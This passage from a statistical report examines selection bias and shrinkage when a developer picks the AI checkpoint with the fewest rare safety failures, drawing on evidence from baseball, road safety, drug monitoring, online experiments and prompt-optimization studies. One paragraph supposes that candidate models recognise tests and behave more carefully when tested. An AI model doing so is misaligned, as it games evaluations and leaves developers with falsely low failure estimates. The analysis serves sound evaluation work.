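Berman and colleagues repeated the two-arm runs with yes-or-no outcomes at base rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and the rankings on bias and squared error barely changed. Even the lowest of these rates is about 17 times the 0.6% failure rate in the running example. The event counts differ less, since 30 observations at 10% produce three events on average, as do 500 trials at 0.6%. A bigger difference is that their winner is the arm with the most events, whereas the developer wants the fewest, and counts can't go below zero.

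### When the winner has no failures

Several of these corrections fail for a candidate like A. The shrinkage formula for normal data uses each candidate's own standard error. A's 500 outcomes are all the same, so its estimated standard error is zero, the weight on its own data is 1, and its corrected failure rate is still 0%. The Poisson-gamma and beta-binomial models avoid this because they don't estimate a candidate's sampling error from its own outcomes.

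The bootstrap has a similar problem, because resampling A's trials never produces a failure. A version that measures how the lowest rate changes between data sets makes no correction, since the lowest rate is always zero. The version described above makes one only because other candidates sometimes also draw no failures and win the tie. In the running example, it raises A's estimate to about 0.10%, compared with a posterior mean of 0.35%.

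Conditional inference gives the strangest result. Suppose the developer breaks ties at random. Given the other seven counts, A could have won only with no failures, or half the time with one failure by tying with B. If A's failure rate is p and A won, the chance that it had no failures is

1 / (1 + 250p/(1 − p))

Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of 7.1%, about twelve times the ordinary 3/n limit. If ties always went to B, A could have won only with zero failures. A's count would then add no information beyond the win, and the limit would be 100%. Winning against low counts requires few failures, so a method that conditions on the win discards most of the evidence.

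Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey encountered the same problem with normal data, where the conditional interval can become infinitely long when arms are close. Their hybrid method limits its length using an interval that holds for all arms at once. For failure counts, such a simultaneous limit is simple to compute and requires no prior. If eight candidates all had a rate of 1.0%, the chance that at least one would complete its 500 trials without a failure would be only 5%, so 1.0% is a valid 95% upper limit for A even after selection. With Berman and colleagues' settings, a hybrid limit for A couldn't exceed about 1.5%.

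They also describe the hybrid's intervals in their simulations as overly conservative. But in small samples with yes-or-no outcomes, both the hybrid and sample splitting produced intervals that missed the true value too often.

### Holding back some of the trials

Sample splitting needs no prior and no model of how candidates differ, but when failures are rare, each half of the data contains very few of them. Halving 500 trials at a failure rate of 0.6% leaves 1.5 expected failures for choosing a candidate and another 1.5 for estimating its rate. A candidate with that rate has a 22% chance of having no failures in the second half.

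The table compares three methods for groups of eight candidates whose true rates follow the gamma prior of the running example. The posterior mean uses the correct prior, an advantage no developer has in practice.

| Method | True rate of the selected candidate | Average surprise | Typical error (root mean square) | Chance of reporting 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, 500 trials | 0.39% | +0.29 points | 0.35 points | 58% |
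| Posterior mean, 500 trials | 0.39% | 0 | 0.18 points | none |
| Choose on 250 trials, estimate on 250 | 0.45% | 0 | 0.42 points | 37% |

Splitting removes the bias, but its typical error is larger than that of the uncorrected rate. It also leads to a worse choice of candidate, and in more than a third of comparisons the developer would still report 0%.

Cross-fitting uses the data more fully, but it's less clear which candidate the estimate describes. If eight candidates are identical, selecting on each half of the data gives the same candidate only an eighth of the time. In this example, the cross-fitted estimate averages 0.45%, which is the average true failure rate of candidates chosen on 250 trials. A developer who deploys the candidate with the fewest failures in all 500 trials gets an average true rate of 0.39%, so the estimate would be slightly too high.

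The split doesn't have to be even. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, study how to allocate observations when an experiment must both pick a treatment and estimate its effect. They judge a design by the squared difference between the selected treatment's estimate and the best treatment's true effect. If the estimate is unbiased after selection, the average of this squared difference is

gap² × chance of a wrong choice + variance of the estimate

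In the earlier group, four candidates have a failure rate of 0.4% and four have a rate of 0.8%. If the developer splits the 500 trials evenly between choosing and estimating, they pick one of the better candidates 74% of the time, compared with 85% when they use all 500 to choose. Wrong choices account for only about a sixth of the total squared error, because an estimate from 250 trials is so noisy. Choosing on 100 trials and estimating on 400 lowers the typical combined error from 0.49 to 0.45 percentage points. But the developer would then pick one of the better candidates only 61% of the time, and regret would rise from 0.10 to 0.16 points. A developer who cares more about deploying a safe model than about reporting its failure rate accurately should not minimise this combined error.

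### Shrinkage with the wrong prior

Six employees of Meta, the company that runs Facebook, developed a version of shrinkage for online experiments and tested it themselves. Their paper, *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, uses a normal prior whose variance differs from one experiment to the next. If τ is the prior variance learned from past experiments, and d is the distance between an estimate and the prior mean, the prior variance for that experiment becomes

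(d² + τ) / 4

This variance sets the weight on the experiment's own data in the usual way. An estimate close to the prior mean shrinks more than it would under ordinary shrinkage (the paper's "global shrinkage"). An estimate more than about 1.7 prior standard deviations from the mean shrinks less, and an extremely large one hardly shrinks at all.

With a normal approximation, the formula lowers A's estimate in the running example from 0.35% to 0.31%. For the clean candidate whose rivals failed 9 to 15 times, it lowers the estimate from 1.0% to 0.53%. That is a fairly good compromise between the two cases, but the method also treats some of A's luck as evidence that A is different.

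The Meta researchers selected simulated experiments whose estimates passed a significance threshold and measured the errors in these winners' estimates. With the correct prior, global shrinkage had no bias after selection, as expected from theory, while the uncorrected estimates were too high. The researchers then made the prior wrong in three ways.

The simulations first set the prior mean to zero, although the true effects averaged more than zero. Global shrinkage performed best when this mismatch was small, but got worse as the mismatch grew. The hybrid was more accurate than the uncorrected estimates at every level of mismatch. Zero is a cautious prior mean for online experiments, where it means that a change has no effect. A developer adapting this setup to failure rates should choose a different value, because a failure rate of zero means perfect safety.

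Performance suffered more when true effects were drawn from a distribution with heavier tails than the normal prior. In the most extreme case, global shrinkage was worse than no correction. The hybrid did better than the uncorrected estimates at every tail weight tested.

Their third test concerned hidden selection. An experiment had to pass on two correlated measures, but the correction used only one. As the correlation rose, global shrinkage pulled the winners' estimates down too far. The hybrid had less bias but higher squared error, and its intervals became wider than necessary. In this simulation, success on the unused measure suggested a better true result on the other. In the earlier example of helpful models that leak more passwords, success on helpfulness would suggest a higher leak rate, so the shrunken failure rate would be too low.

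The researchers also used 167 real experiments that Meta had rerun on new participants. The average absolute difference from the repeated result, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the uncorrected estimates, 1.121 for global shrinkage (12% lower) and 1.012 for the hybrid (21% lower). Chance in the repeated experiments contributes to all three figures, so even a perfect estimate would not score zero.

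A shorter 2025 version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* reports that the 90% intervals had measured coverage of 92% without correction and 91% with either kind of shrinkage. The uncorrected intervals evidently needed little correction, so these experiments are a weak test of whether shrinkage repairs intervals after severe selection. Neither version gives a margin of error for the differences in accuracy. The result favours shrinkage, but it comes from the method's own developers, who used effects with roughly normal errors and had a large stock of past experiments to learn from.

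### How to score an estimate of a rare rate

Most of these comparisons use squared error, which measures accuracy poorly at low failure rates. If the true rate is 0.6% and the developer reports 0.06%, the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, but the error is only 0.54 percentage points, so it gets the same penalty as reporting 30.54% for a true rate of 30%. Squared error also penalizes a tenfold overstatement (6% instead of 0.6%) a hundred times more than the tenfold understatement.

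Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of losses for this problem. They study how to estimate the chance that a small language model outputs a particular token, for probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. For a true rate q and a reported rate p, their loss is the integral from q to p of

(t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

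The exponent α sets how heavily errors near zero count. With α = 0, the loss is squared error apart from a constant factor. With α = 2 and ε = 0, it is the Itakura–Saito loss, which earlier work on the same problem used:

ln(p/q) + q/p − 1

This penalty depends only on the ratio of the two rates. It is 6.7 for a tenfold understatement and 1.4 for a tenfold overstatement. Without the small constant ε, the penalty for a report of 0% would be infinite, and a single such report would decide any comparison of methods. At α = 1.5, understatements and overstatements by the same factor receive about the same penalty. If ε is a thousandth of the true rate, the penalty for a report of 0% is then about 20 times that for a tenfold error.

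The loss is proper, meaning that honest reporting minimises its expected value. Differentiating the expected loss with respect to p shows that the best report is the posterior mean for any α and ε. Squared error on the logarithm of the rate is not proper, so under that score the best report for A would be 0.31% instead of 0.35%.

Common failures can dominate a loss averaged over candidates with very different rates, so Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by a power of the true rate. The average is still lowest when every report equals the true rate, but someone uncertain about the true rate can lower the expected loss by reporting something other than the posterior mean. With α = 1.5 and their scale-neutral weights, the best report for A again falls to about 0.31%. With α = 2, the scale-neutral weight is constant, so the posterior mean remains the best report.

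The choice of loss function can reverse the ranking of two estimators. Parulekar and Liu compared their estimator, which searches for activations that make the model produce a given token, with an older method that recombines parts of observed activations. When the loss penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, their estimator was better on models with one and four layers and nearly tied on a model with two. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Neither method uses shrinkage, but the same reversal could occur when a developer compares corrections for failure counts.

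In the earlier comparison of eight candidates, the uncorrected rate and the rate from the held-out half both have infinite expected loss under the Itakura–Saito loss, because each is sometimes 0%. The posterior mean's expected loss is 0.11, about the same as the loss from overstating a rate by two-thirds.

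## Evidence from other fields with sparse counts

In baseball and online experiments, statisticians have shrunk noisy measurements and checked the resulting estimates against later data. Road-safety engineers and drug regulators use similar methods on much sparser counts, but the truth is harder to observe in those fields. A comparison with later data doesn't rely on assumed true rates, as a simulation does, but the later data are noisy too, and most studies score every unit rather than only the one that would be selected.

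### Baseball averages

Efron and Morris predicted the 1970 batting averages of 18 players from their first 45 at-bats (counted attempts to get a hit), in which each player had about 12 hits. They transformed the averages so that all had roughly the same sampling error, then fitted a normal prior, which gave a player's own record a weight of only 0.21. They treated each player's average over the rest of the season, based on 70 to 586 at-bats, as the true value.

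Shrinkage cut the total squared error on the transformed scale by 71%, from 17.56 to 5.01. The statistician J. W. Tukey had said in 1972 that such methods would save no more than 10% in practice. But predicting the group average for all 18 players would have reduced the error almost as much, to about 5.7. Most of the gain therefore came from moving the estimates toward the group average at all, and only a little from calculating how far to move them.

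For three players, the shrunken prediction was worse than the early average. Clemente's prediction was 5.6 percentage points too low, while his early average was 5.4 points too high. Swoboda started at 24.4% and then hit 23.0%, but shrinkage raised his prediction to 25.9%. Rodriguez started at 22.2% and then hit 22.6%, but shrinkage raised his prediction to 25.4%.

The players at the two ends of the list are the closest match to a selected candidate.

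| Players | Early average | Shrunken prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three highest early averages | 37.8% | 28.6% | 30.7% |
| Three lowest early averages | 17.8% | 24.4% | 26.7% |

If hits were failures, a developer would pick from the bottom row, where the early averages were too low by 8.9 points and the shrunken predictions by 2.3. Shrinkage only slightly reduced the error for Alvis, who had the lowest early average. He started at 15.6%, got a prediction of 23.9% and then hit 20.0%, though in only 70 at-bats.

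*James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* uses the same players with 90 early at-bats each and reports that squared error fell by about half. But 45 of each player's at-bats are random draws based on his later average, so this is not a second field test.

Brown (2008) ran a larger test in *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages*, using the first three months of the 2005 season to predict players' averages for the rest of it. In the first period, 567 players had at least 11 at-bats, and the predictions were tested on the 499 of them who also had at least 11 in the second. The table gives each method's squared error as a share of the error from using a player's own early average, after subtracting the error expected from chance in the later data.

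| Prediction | All batters | Non-pitchers | Pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own early average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group average | 0.852 | 0.378 | 0.127 |
| Normal prior, moments | 0.593 | 0.387 | 0.129 |
| Normal prior, maximum likelihood | 0.902 | 0.398 | 0.117 |
| James–Stein | 0.525 | 0.359 | 0.164 |
| Nonparametric empirical Bayes | 0.508 | 0.372 | 0.212 |

With all batters in one pool, maximum likelihood did worse than ignoring the individual records. Pitchers, whose main job is to throw the ball, hit 15.3% in the first half and averaged 25 at-bats, compared with 25.5% and 158 for the others. Maximum likelihood gave most weight to the players with many at-bats, whose averages lie close together, so it estimated that true ability hardly varies and moved almost all the players' estimates to nearly the same value. A developer would risk the same error by pooling new mitigations with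 older, better-tested ones.

Once Brown separated pitchers from other players, every other method predicted far better than the players' own early averages, but shrinkage was hardly better than the group average. Putting the players into sensible groups mattered more than the choice of prior. His simulations showed that chance alone could change how the methods ranked from one season to the next. The only result he considered certain was that a player's own early average is the worst predictor.

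Players' own averages predicted better with more data. *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* estimates that a non-pitcher would need about one and a half seasons of at-bats before his own average predicted better than the group's, and a pitcher would need more than three. This calculation assumes that ability stays constant. Brown compared the two halves of the season for 496 players and found only slight signs of change overall and no individual player whose ability had clearly shifted.

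### Crash counts at dangerous road sites

Road engineers often choose sites for treatment because of a high recent crash count. Some of those sites were only unlucky, so their counts would fall even without treatment. This is called regression to the mean, and it makes a useless treatment look effective.

*Estimating safety by the empirical Bayes method* (Hauer, Harwood and colleagues) gives two reasons for shrinking crash counts. Two or three years of records are often too few for a precise estimate, and the raw count is biased whenever a site's record is connected with the reason for studying it.

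Hauer's before-and-after method starts with a regression on similar sites, which predicts the number of crashes μ from features such as traffic volume. Sites with the same features still differ, and a gamma prior with mean μ and shape φ describes those differences. For a site with y crashes, the posterior mean is

μ(φ + y) / (φ + μ)

This is the Poisson-gamma estimate with φ in place of a and each site's prior mean taken from a regression. Engineers then adjust it for any change in traffic and for the length of the period after treatment. They compare the result, which is the number of crashes expected without treatment, with the actual number.

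Suppose similar sites average 3 crashes, φ is 4, and a site had 10 crashes before treatment and 5 after. Comparing the raw counts gives a 50% reduction. But the formula gives 3 × 14/7, or 6 expected crashes without treatment, so the estimated reduction is only 17%. Engineers add up the results from many sites because a single count is too noisy.

The bias can be large. Under the same prior, about 4.5% of sites would have 8 or more crashes. Those sites would average 9.2 crashes in the first period and 5.7 in the next, so a treatment with no effect would appear to prevent nearly 40% of their crashes.

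That figure follows from the assumed prior, not from field data. TØI (2007), the Norwegian institute of transport economics, reviewed the research and called empirical Bayes the state of the art for managing accident black spots. Norway introduced a method of this kind in 2002, although few other European countries had. The endorsement does not establish how much error the method removes at real sites. Measuring that would require comparing the estimates for untreated sites with many crashes against the next period's counts, as Brown did with batters.

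The lecture slides *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021) raise a common objection, that engineers use the same crash counts twice, to fit the regression and to update it. One site's count has almost no effect on its own prior when there are a thousand sites, but with eight candidates, each one supplies an eighth of the data used to fit its prior.

The before-and-after problem also arises when a developer tries to repair a bad candidate. In the running example, H failed 7 times in 500 trials. Suppose the developer adds a filter, runs another 500 trials and sees 4 failures. The raw count fell by 43%. But H's posterior mean failure rate is 0.93%, so the developer should have expected 4.7 failures even without the filter. Relative to that, the estimated reduction is 14%. Under the model, an unchanged H would have 4 or fewer failures 52% of the time.

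### Drug side effects with few reports

Drug regulators collect reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a drug caused a side effect. For each pair of a drug and a side effect, analysts divide the number of reports by the number expected if the two were unrelated. They calculate the expected number from how often the drug and the side effect each appear in the database. For rare pairs, the expected number can be far below one, so a single report can produce a very large ratio.

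DuMouchel's gamma-Poisson shrinker treats the number of reports as Poisson with mean λE, where E is the expected number and λ is the true ratio. The prior for λ is a mixture of two gamma distributions:

w × Gamma(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) × Gamma(a₂, b₂)

One component can describe the many pairs with ratios near or below one, while the other allows for a few very high ratios. Analysts fit all five parameters by maximum likelihood, which is feasible because a database contains many thousands of pairs.

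For example, a pair with one report and 0.05 expected has an observed ratio of 20. If w = 0.1, a₁ = 0.2, b₁ = 0.06, a₂ = 1.4 and b₂ = 1.8, the pair has a 20% chance of belonging to the component with high ratios, and its posterior mean is 3.2. A pair with 20 reports and one expected has the same observed ratio, but it almost certainly belongs to that component, and its posterior mean is 19.1. DuMouchel ranks pairs by a geometric mean, which is somewhat lower than the ordinary posterior mean and also discounts the single report heavily.

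A prior this wide would be a poor choice for checkpoints, because drugs differ in their side effects far more than similar checkpoints are likely to differ in their failure rates. Candidate A had no failures when the group's rate implied 3. The mixture above would give it a ratio of 0.25, or a failure rate of 0.15%, compared with 0.35% under the gamma prior fitted to the eight candidates.

These estimates are also harder to check than a batting average. Later research that confirms a side effect supports ranking the pair highly, but doesn't show that 3.2 was a better estimate of the ratio than 20. The reports don't include how many people took the drug without harm, and many side effects go unreported. A test against confirmed side effects therefore measures something closer to regret than to post-selection surprise. Drug monitoring shows that people can apply the Poisson-gamma model to very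 sparse counts, but provides little evidence about how accurate the resulting rates are.

### Online experiments

Facebook's experiments resemble a comparison of mitigations because each experiment tests several versions of the same thing. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon, 2019) used 17 of these experiments from 2017, each with 3 to 72 arms and between 3,000 and more than 5 million people. The arms were different messages asking users to do something, such as update an email address. About 2.5% of users complied, on average, weighted by sample size.

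The researchers had no later data for these experiments. They treated the measured rates as the truth, simulated new experiments a fifth of the size and shrank the results with a James–Stein estimator. The total squared error across the arms did not rise in any experiment. It fell by about 15% on average, by about 10% in most experiments and by about half in two.

These gains are much smaller than in baseball, partly because most of the arms had far more data than a batter with 45 at-bats. The design may also understate the gains. Measured rates vary more than true rates because they include chance variation, so the simulated arms probably differed more than the real ones did, and shrinkage helps less when true differences are large.

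Shrinkage reduced squared error for between 85% and 90% of the arms, and the arms that lost accuracy were mostly the extreme ones. The 95% intervals, which allowed for uncertainty about the prior, had coverage of at least 90% for 90% of arms, but coverage was worst for extreme arms. Dimmery and colleagues accept the worse results for extreme arms because they worry most about overestimating the best arm. The poor coverage matters more to a developer who reports an interval for the selected candidate.

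They also simulated experiments that ran in batches. After each batch, they refitted a beta-binomial model to the arms' results and gave more users to the arms most likely to be best. By the end of the median simulation, shrinkage had typically reduced the total loss from showing users inferior arms by about 10%, although in three experiments it did a few percentage points worse. The best arm often got fewer users early on, but typically had 5 to 10% more by the end.

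A developer who can test in rounds could use shrinkage in the same way to decide which candidates get more trials. Even where shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged, it can keep a candidate that did well by chance from getting most of the second-round trials. The benefit may differ in size from Facebook's, because showing a user a poor message does Facebook some harm, whereas a failure during safety testing usually does little harm.

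Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, measured errors after selection more directly. They used more than 1,000 week-long experiments from one large product, each with at least a million users. They fitted the priors to half of the experiments and tested the corrections on the rest. In each test experiment, they split the users at random, estimated the effect from one part, and treated the effect measured in the other part as the truth.

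The table covers the experiments whose first part gave a statistically significant result at the 5% level, 68 for a measure of user engagement and 75 for page-loading time. Error is the root mean squared error in the researchers' units, and coverage is for 95% intervals.

| Method | Engagement, error | Engagement, coverage | Loading time, error | Loading time, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.38 | 80.9% | 6.89 | 81.3% |
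| Normal prior | 5.47 | 85.3% | 5.82 | 88.0% |
| Three-part prior | 3.33 | 94.1% | 3.93 | 94.7% |
| Conditional maximum likelihood | 3.88 | 100% | 5.27 | 98.7% |
| Rough guess at the share of real effects | 3.80 | 94.1% | 5.19 | 90.7% |

The normal prior reduced the error by about 15%. The three-part prior, a mixture of zero effects, modest effects and occasional large ones, reduced it by 48% for engagement and 43% for loading time. According to Deng and colleagues, 70% to 80% of changes to a mature product cannot affect a measure such as revenue. A single normal distribution has to cover both those changes and the few with large effects, so it shrinks estimates too little for the changes with no effect and too much for those with large effects.

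Conditional maximum likelihood corrects each estimate for having passed the significance threshold, without using other experiments. It reduced the error considerably, but its intervals for engagement were about 2.3 times as wide as the uncorrected ones, which makes 100% coverage easy to reach.

The rough guess in the last row requires only an opinion about how often changes have a real effect, not a fitted prior. With odds of 7 to 1 against a real effect, it did almost as well on engagement as the three-part prior. With even odds, its error was 5.50, no better than with the normal prior. The researchers chose the 7 to 1 odds to match the share of significant results, so those odds weren't an independent guess. Still, the result suggests that a developer with few past comparisons can gain a lot from one well-informed assumption, but much less if the assumption is careless.

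The two parts of each experiment ran in the same week on the same product, so the true effect was the same in both. This design isolates the error due to selection, but makes prediction easier than it would be after release. The experiments also had to pass a threshold to be selected, whereas a developer picks the best of a group.

### How far AI candidates resemble these units

| Units | How many | Does the true rate stay the same? | Do the units react to measurement? |
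|---|---|---|---|
| Batters | 18 or 567 | Nearly, within a season | Players and opponents can adjust |
| Road sites | Often hundreds or thousands | Changes with traffic | No, but engineers treat the worst sites |
| Drug and side-effect pairs | Many thousands | Changes with prescribing and reporting habits | Publicity can bring in more reports |
| Facebook arms | 3 to 72 per experiment | Yes, by design of the simulation | Not in the simulation |
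| Experiments on one product | More than 1,000 | Yes, within the same week | Probably little |
| AI checkpoints or mitigations | Often tens or fewer | Yes, if the model and the mix of prompts stay fixed | A model may recognise a test |

The clearest disadvantage is the small number of candidates. Deng and colleagues say that empirical Bayes typically needs at least 50 to 100 past experiments to fit a prior, and Brown thought that 81 pitchers might be too few for his nonparametric method. In the Facebook simulations, however, shrinkage already helped with three arms and gave nearly its full benefit with about ten. But that benefit is an average over all the arms, most of which had far more events than a candidate with three failures. A developer with eight candidates can expect better estimates overall, but can be much less sure of the estimate for the candidate they pick.

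True failure rates are more stable in AI testing than in baseball or road safety, because a saved checkpoint doesn't change, while batters get tired or injured and traffic grows. The checkpoint's rate stays the same as long as the developer draws new trials from the same mix of prompts. After release, users bring different prompts, which can change the rate for every candidate at once. Shrinkage can't correct for that, because the eight original counts contain no information about the new prompts.

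Reactions to measurement could be a bigger problem for AI models than for roads or batters. If every candidate behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, the group's measured failure rate will be too low, and so will every estimate shrunk toward it. If only one candidate has learned to recognise tests, its low count will look like a real improvement. A statistical model that allows for exceptional candidates would then shrink that count less, making the error worse. Held-out trials wouldn't reveal the problem if they looked like the original test, because the candidate would recognise them too.

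## Experiments on language models with held-out tests

Four studies from 2026 come closer to a developer's problem because they compare versions of a language-model system on one set of test items and check the result on others. All four mainly measure accuracy on questions with known answers, where success is usually common, and three compare prompts instead of checkpoints. None applies shrinkage to rare safety failures. In these studies, an overstated accuracy corresponds to a positive post-selection surprise in the error rate.

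### Choosing among rewritten instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, test shrinkage most directly. They have openly released Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each of about 20 rounds, the model receives its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The program scores all four on a small set of 16 to 256 items and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The items normally stay the same from round to round and come from one of three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77), or solving school maths problems (GSM8K).

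Another 600 items are held out from the selection. In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on these items, which estimates its true gain over the current instruction with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 percentage points. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task, so there were many chances for a harmful rewrite to look good on a small test.

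### Errors that the candidates share

A rewrite's measured gain is its score minus the current instruction's score on the same items. Hu and Tang split it into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + c + the rewrite's own error

The error c is the same for all four rewrites, because each is compared with the same current instruction on the same items. If that instruction happened to do badly on these items, all four gains look too large by the same amount.

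Subtracting the average of the four measured gains removes c. What remains is each rewrite's advantage over the average rewrite. If the true gains have variance s² and the rewrites' own errors have variance e², both with normal distributions, the expected true advantage is

s² / (s² + e²) × measured advantage

This factor serves the same purpose as the weight of 0.42 in the running example, but e² covers only the errors that candidates don't share. Hu and Tang estimate e² by computing the variance across items of the difference between two rewrites' scores, halving it and dividing by the number of items. If two rewrites get exactly the same items right, e² is zero, however uncertain their accuracy is. In Hu and Tang's runs, shared error made up 40% to 56% of the noise variance in a measured gain.

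Suppose that a rewrite's own error on 16 items has a standard deviation of 7 points. On TREC, true gains typically varied by about 7 points within a round, which gives a factor of 0.5. On Banking77 with a newer Qwen model they varied by about 1 point, which gives 0.02. The model also predicts how much the best of four rewrites overstates its gain on fresh items:

(1 − factor) × √(s² + e²) × 1.03

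where 1.03 is the average of the highest of four standard normal values. That is about 5 points in the TREC case and 7 in the Banking77 case.

The same adjustment matters for failure counts. The moment fit in the running example attributes a variance of 3 to chance, which assumes that candidates fail on unrelated prompts. Suppose instead that all eight candidates faced the same 500 prompts and that any two share one failed prompt on average. Two candidates with 3 failures each then differ on 4 prompts instead of 6, and the chance variance that is specific to each candidate falls to about 2. The weight on each candidate's own data rises from 0.42 to 0.61, and A's estimate falls from 0.35% to 0.23%. The group's rate of 0.6% still contains the shared error, so it is less certain than it would be if the 24 failures were independent.

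### Shrinking the winner's advantage

To check the model, Hu and Tang randomly divided the held-out items into a small selection set and a larger set, whose results they treated as the truth. They picked the best rewrite of each round on the selection set, measured its advantage on the larger set, and repeated this 200 times in each of nine settings. With 16 items in the selection set, the winner's advantage over the average rewrite on the larger set was between 1% and 51% of its advantage on the selection set.

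The normal model predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.064. Its predictions were too optimistic where a few rewrites performed very badly and the true gains had heavy tails. Using the observed distribution of true gains instead lowered the average error to 0.034. Both predictions depend on held-out results, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

Hu and Tang therefore also estimated the shrinkage factor from a run's own logs, using only the current and earlier rounds. On 16 items, the winners' average advantage differed from the held-out average by 5.0 points without shrinkage and by at most 0.6 points with it. In these experiments, data from the candidates themselves were enough to remove most of the average gap.

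The estimate for a single run was much less reliable. With 16 items, the estimated factor had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 from run to run, so a developer whose true factor was 0.5 could easily get an estimate of 0.3 or 0.7. The candidates also came from runs that had selected on 256 items, which may make the problem easier than in a run that selects on 16 throughout.

For runs that actually used small sets, Hu and Tang predicted how much each accepted gain was overstated. The prediction also requires a prior for the true gains, because accepting only rewrites that beat the current instruction is a further selection step. They took this prior from separate pilot runs. For rewrites accepted in the first round, the average overstatement with 16 items was 9.1 points, compared with a predicted 9.0. It was 3.2 points with 64 items, compared with a predicted 3.8, and 0.1 points with 256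 items, compared with a predicted 1.3.

The close match at 16 items is an average over four settings, and it comes partly from errors that cancelled. A developer working in only one setting can't rely on that cancellation. For the smaller model on TREC, the predicted overstatement was 5.9 points and the actual overstatement was 1.9, while on Banking77 the prediction was 7.0 and the actual figure was 12.9. Each of these averages covers only four to six accepted rewrites.

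### When the same items decide every round

After several rounds on the same items, the current instruction has been chosen partly through luck on those items. Suppose its true accuracy is 70%, but it gets 14 of the 16 selection items right (87.5%). Rewrites that keep most of its wording may get the same items right for the same reasons, in which case all four scores will be about 17.5 points too high.

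Shrinkage across the four rewrites can't detect this shared error because it only compares their scores with one another. It pulls each score toward the group's average, which is itself 17.5 points too high. The shared error would average zero on fresh items, but on reused items earlier rounds have already favoured instructions with lucky scores.

The error grew over the rounds. After round 10, the current instruction's score was too high by 13.6 ± 1.7 points with 16 items, 7.2 ± 1.1 with 64 and 1.7 ± 0.6 with 256. These figures allow for how easy the items were for the starting instruction, and the ± values here and below are standard errors. Hu and Tang wrote down the study's hypotheses in advance and did eight runs in each of four settings. The wrong answers shown to the model came from a separate pool, so selection alone could produce the error. A developer who also trains on prompts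 from the test suite should expect a larger error.

Later acceptances overstated their gains by less than a test on fresh items would predict. With 16 items, the overstatement was 5.2 points instead of 9.7. One possible reason is that a lucky current score is hard to beat, which makes the rule stricter. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in" but did not isolate it as the cause. In one exploratory setting with three runs, they drew new items in every round so that old luck could not carry over. The program then accepted twice as many rewrites but ended with a smaller true gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

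The overstatement also appeared with a newer model and a better starting point. When Qwen3.5-4B began from a competent instruction and selection used 16 items, average gains on those items were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. Validation scores from GEPA, a published prompt optimizer, were also inflated. With 16 validation items, the measured gain was 38.8 points on TREC, compared with a true gain of 19.2, and 18.8 points on Banking77, compared with a true gain of 1.2. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted size because its candidates had already been selected on those same items.

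Running the same 500 prompts after every round of safety training can cause the same error. If the developer continues each round from the checkpoint with the fewest failures, all eight new candidates may descend from one that does unusually well on this suite. If their true failure rates were all twice as high as estimated from the suite, the counts would still range from 0 to 7 and the fitted prior would still look reasonable, but A's expected failure rate would be 0.70% instead of 0.35%.

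### Shrinkage or a fresh audit

Hu and Tang then compared three ways to report a run's total gain: the run's own figure, a shrunken figure, and an audit that scores only the starting and latest instructions on items never used for selection. The table gives the average error and then the root-mean-square error, both in percentage points.

| Estimate of the gain | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
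|---|---|---|---|
| Scores used for selection | +10.8 / 15.5 | +6.1 / 9.0 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
| Shrinkage from the run's own logs | +0.7 / 10.7 | −0.7 / 7.6 | −1.4 / 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 fresh items | 0.0 / 10.7 | −0.3 / 11.9 | +0.1 / 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 fresh items | 0.0 / 5.7 | −0.1 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 fresh items | −0.1 / 4.4 | −0.1 / 4.9 | 0.0 / 5.1 |

Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, shrinkage removed nearly all of the average overstatement but only about a third of the typical error. Within individual settings, the average error of the shrunken estimates still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage overcorrected on TREC, where the first accepted rewrites were large real improvements, and undercorrected on Banking77 and GSM8K, where the shared error from reused items had raised all the candidates' scores.

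The 64-item audit takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a run with 16 selection items uses on its candidates. It has no selection bias in any setting, because its items weren't used to make the choice. Its typical error of 5.7 points is almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2, so it can correct a badly inflated claim but can't confirm a small improvement.

With 256 selection items, both corrections increased the typical error, from 4.7 points for the uncorrected gain to 5.3 after shrinkage and 6.7 with the 64-item audit.

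Selection bias can still arise with a fresh pool if a developer uses it both to choose a prompt and to report the winner's score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, using eleven open-weight models on maths and law questions. An automatic search produced a shortlist of prompts for each model. Within each combination of subject and search method, the highest score on the shortlist averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the study's reference value. Their procedure, SIREN, stayed within about 0.2 points of it. Like cross-fitting, SIREN repeatedly splits the pool, scores the prompts on one part and evaluates them on the other, but it weights all the prompts instead of picking one.

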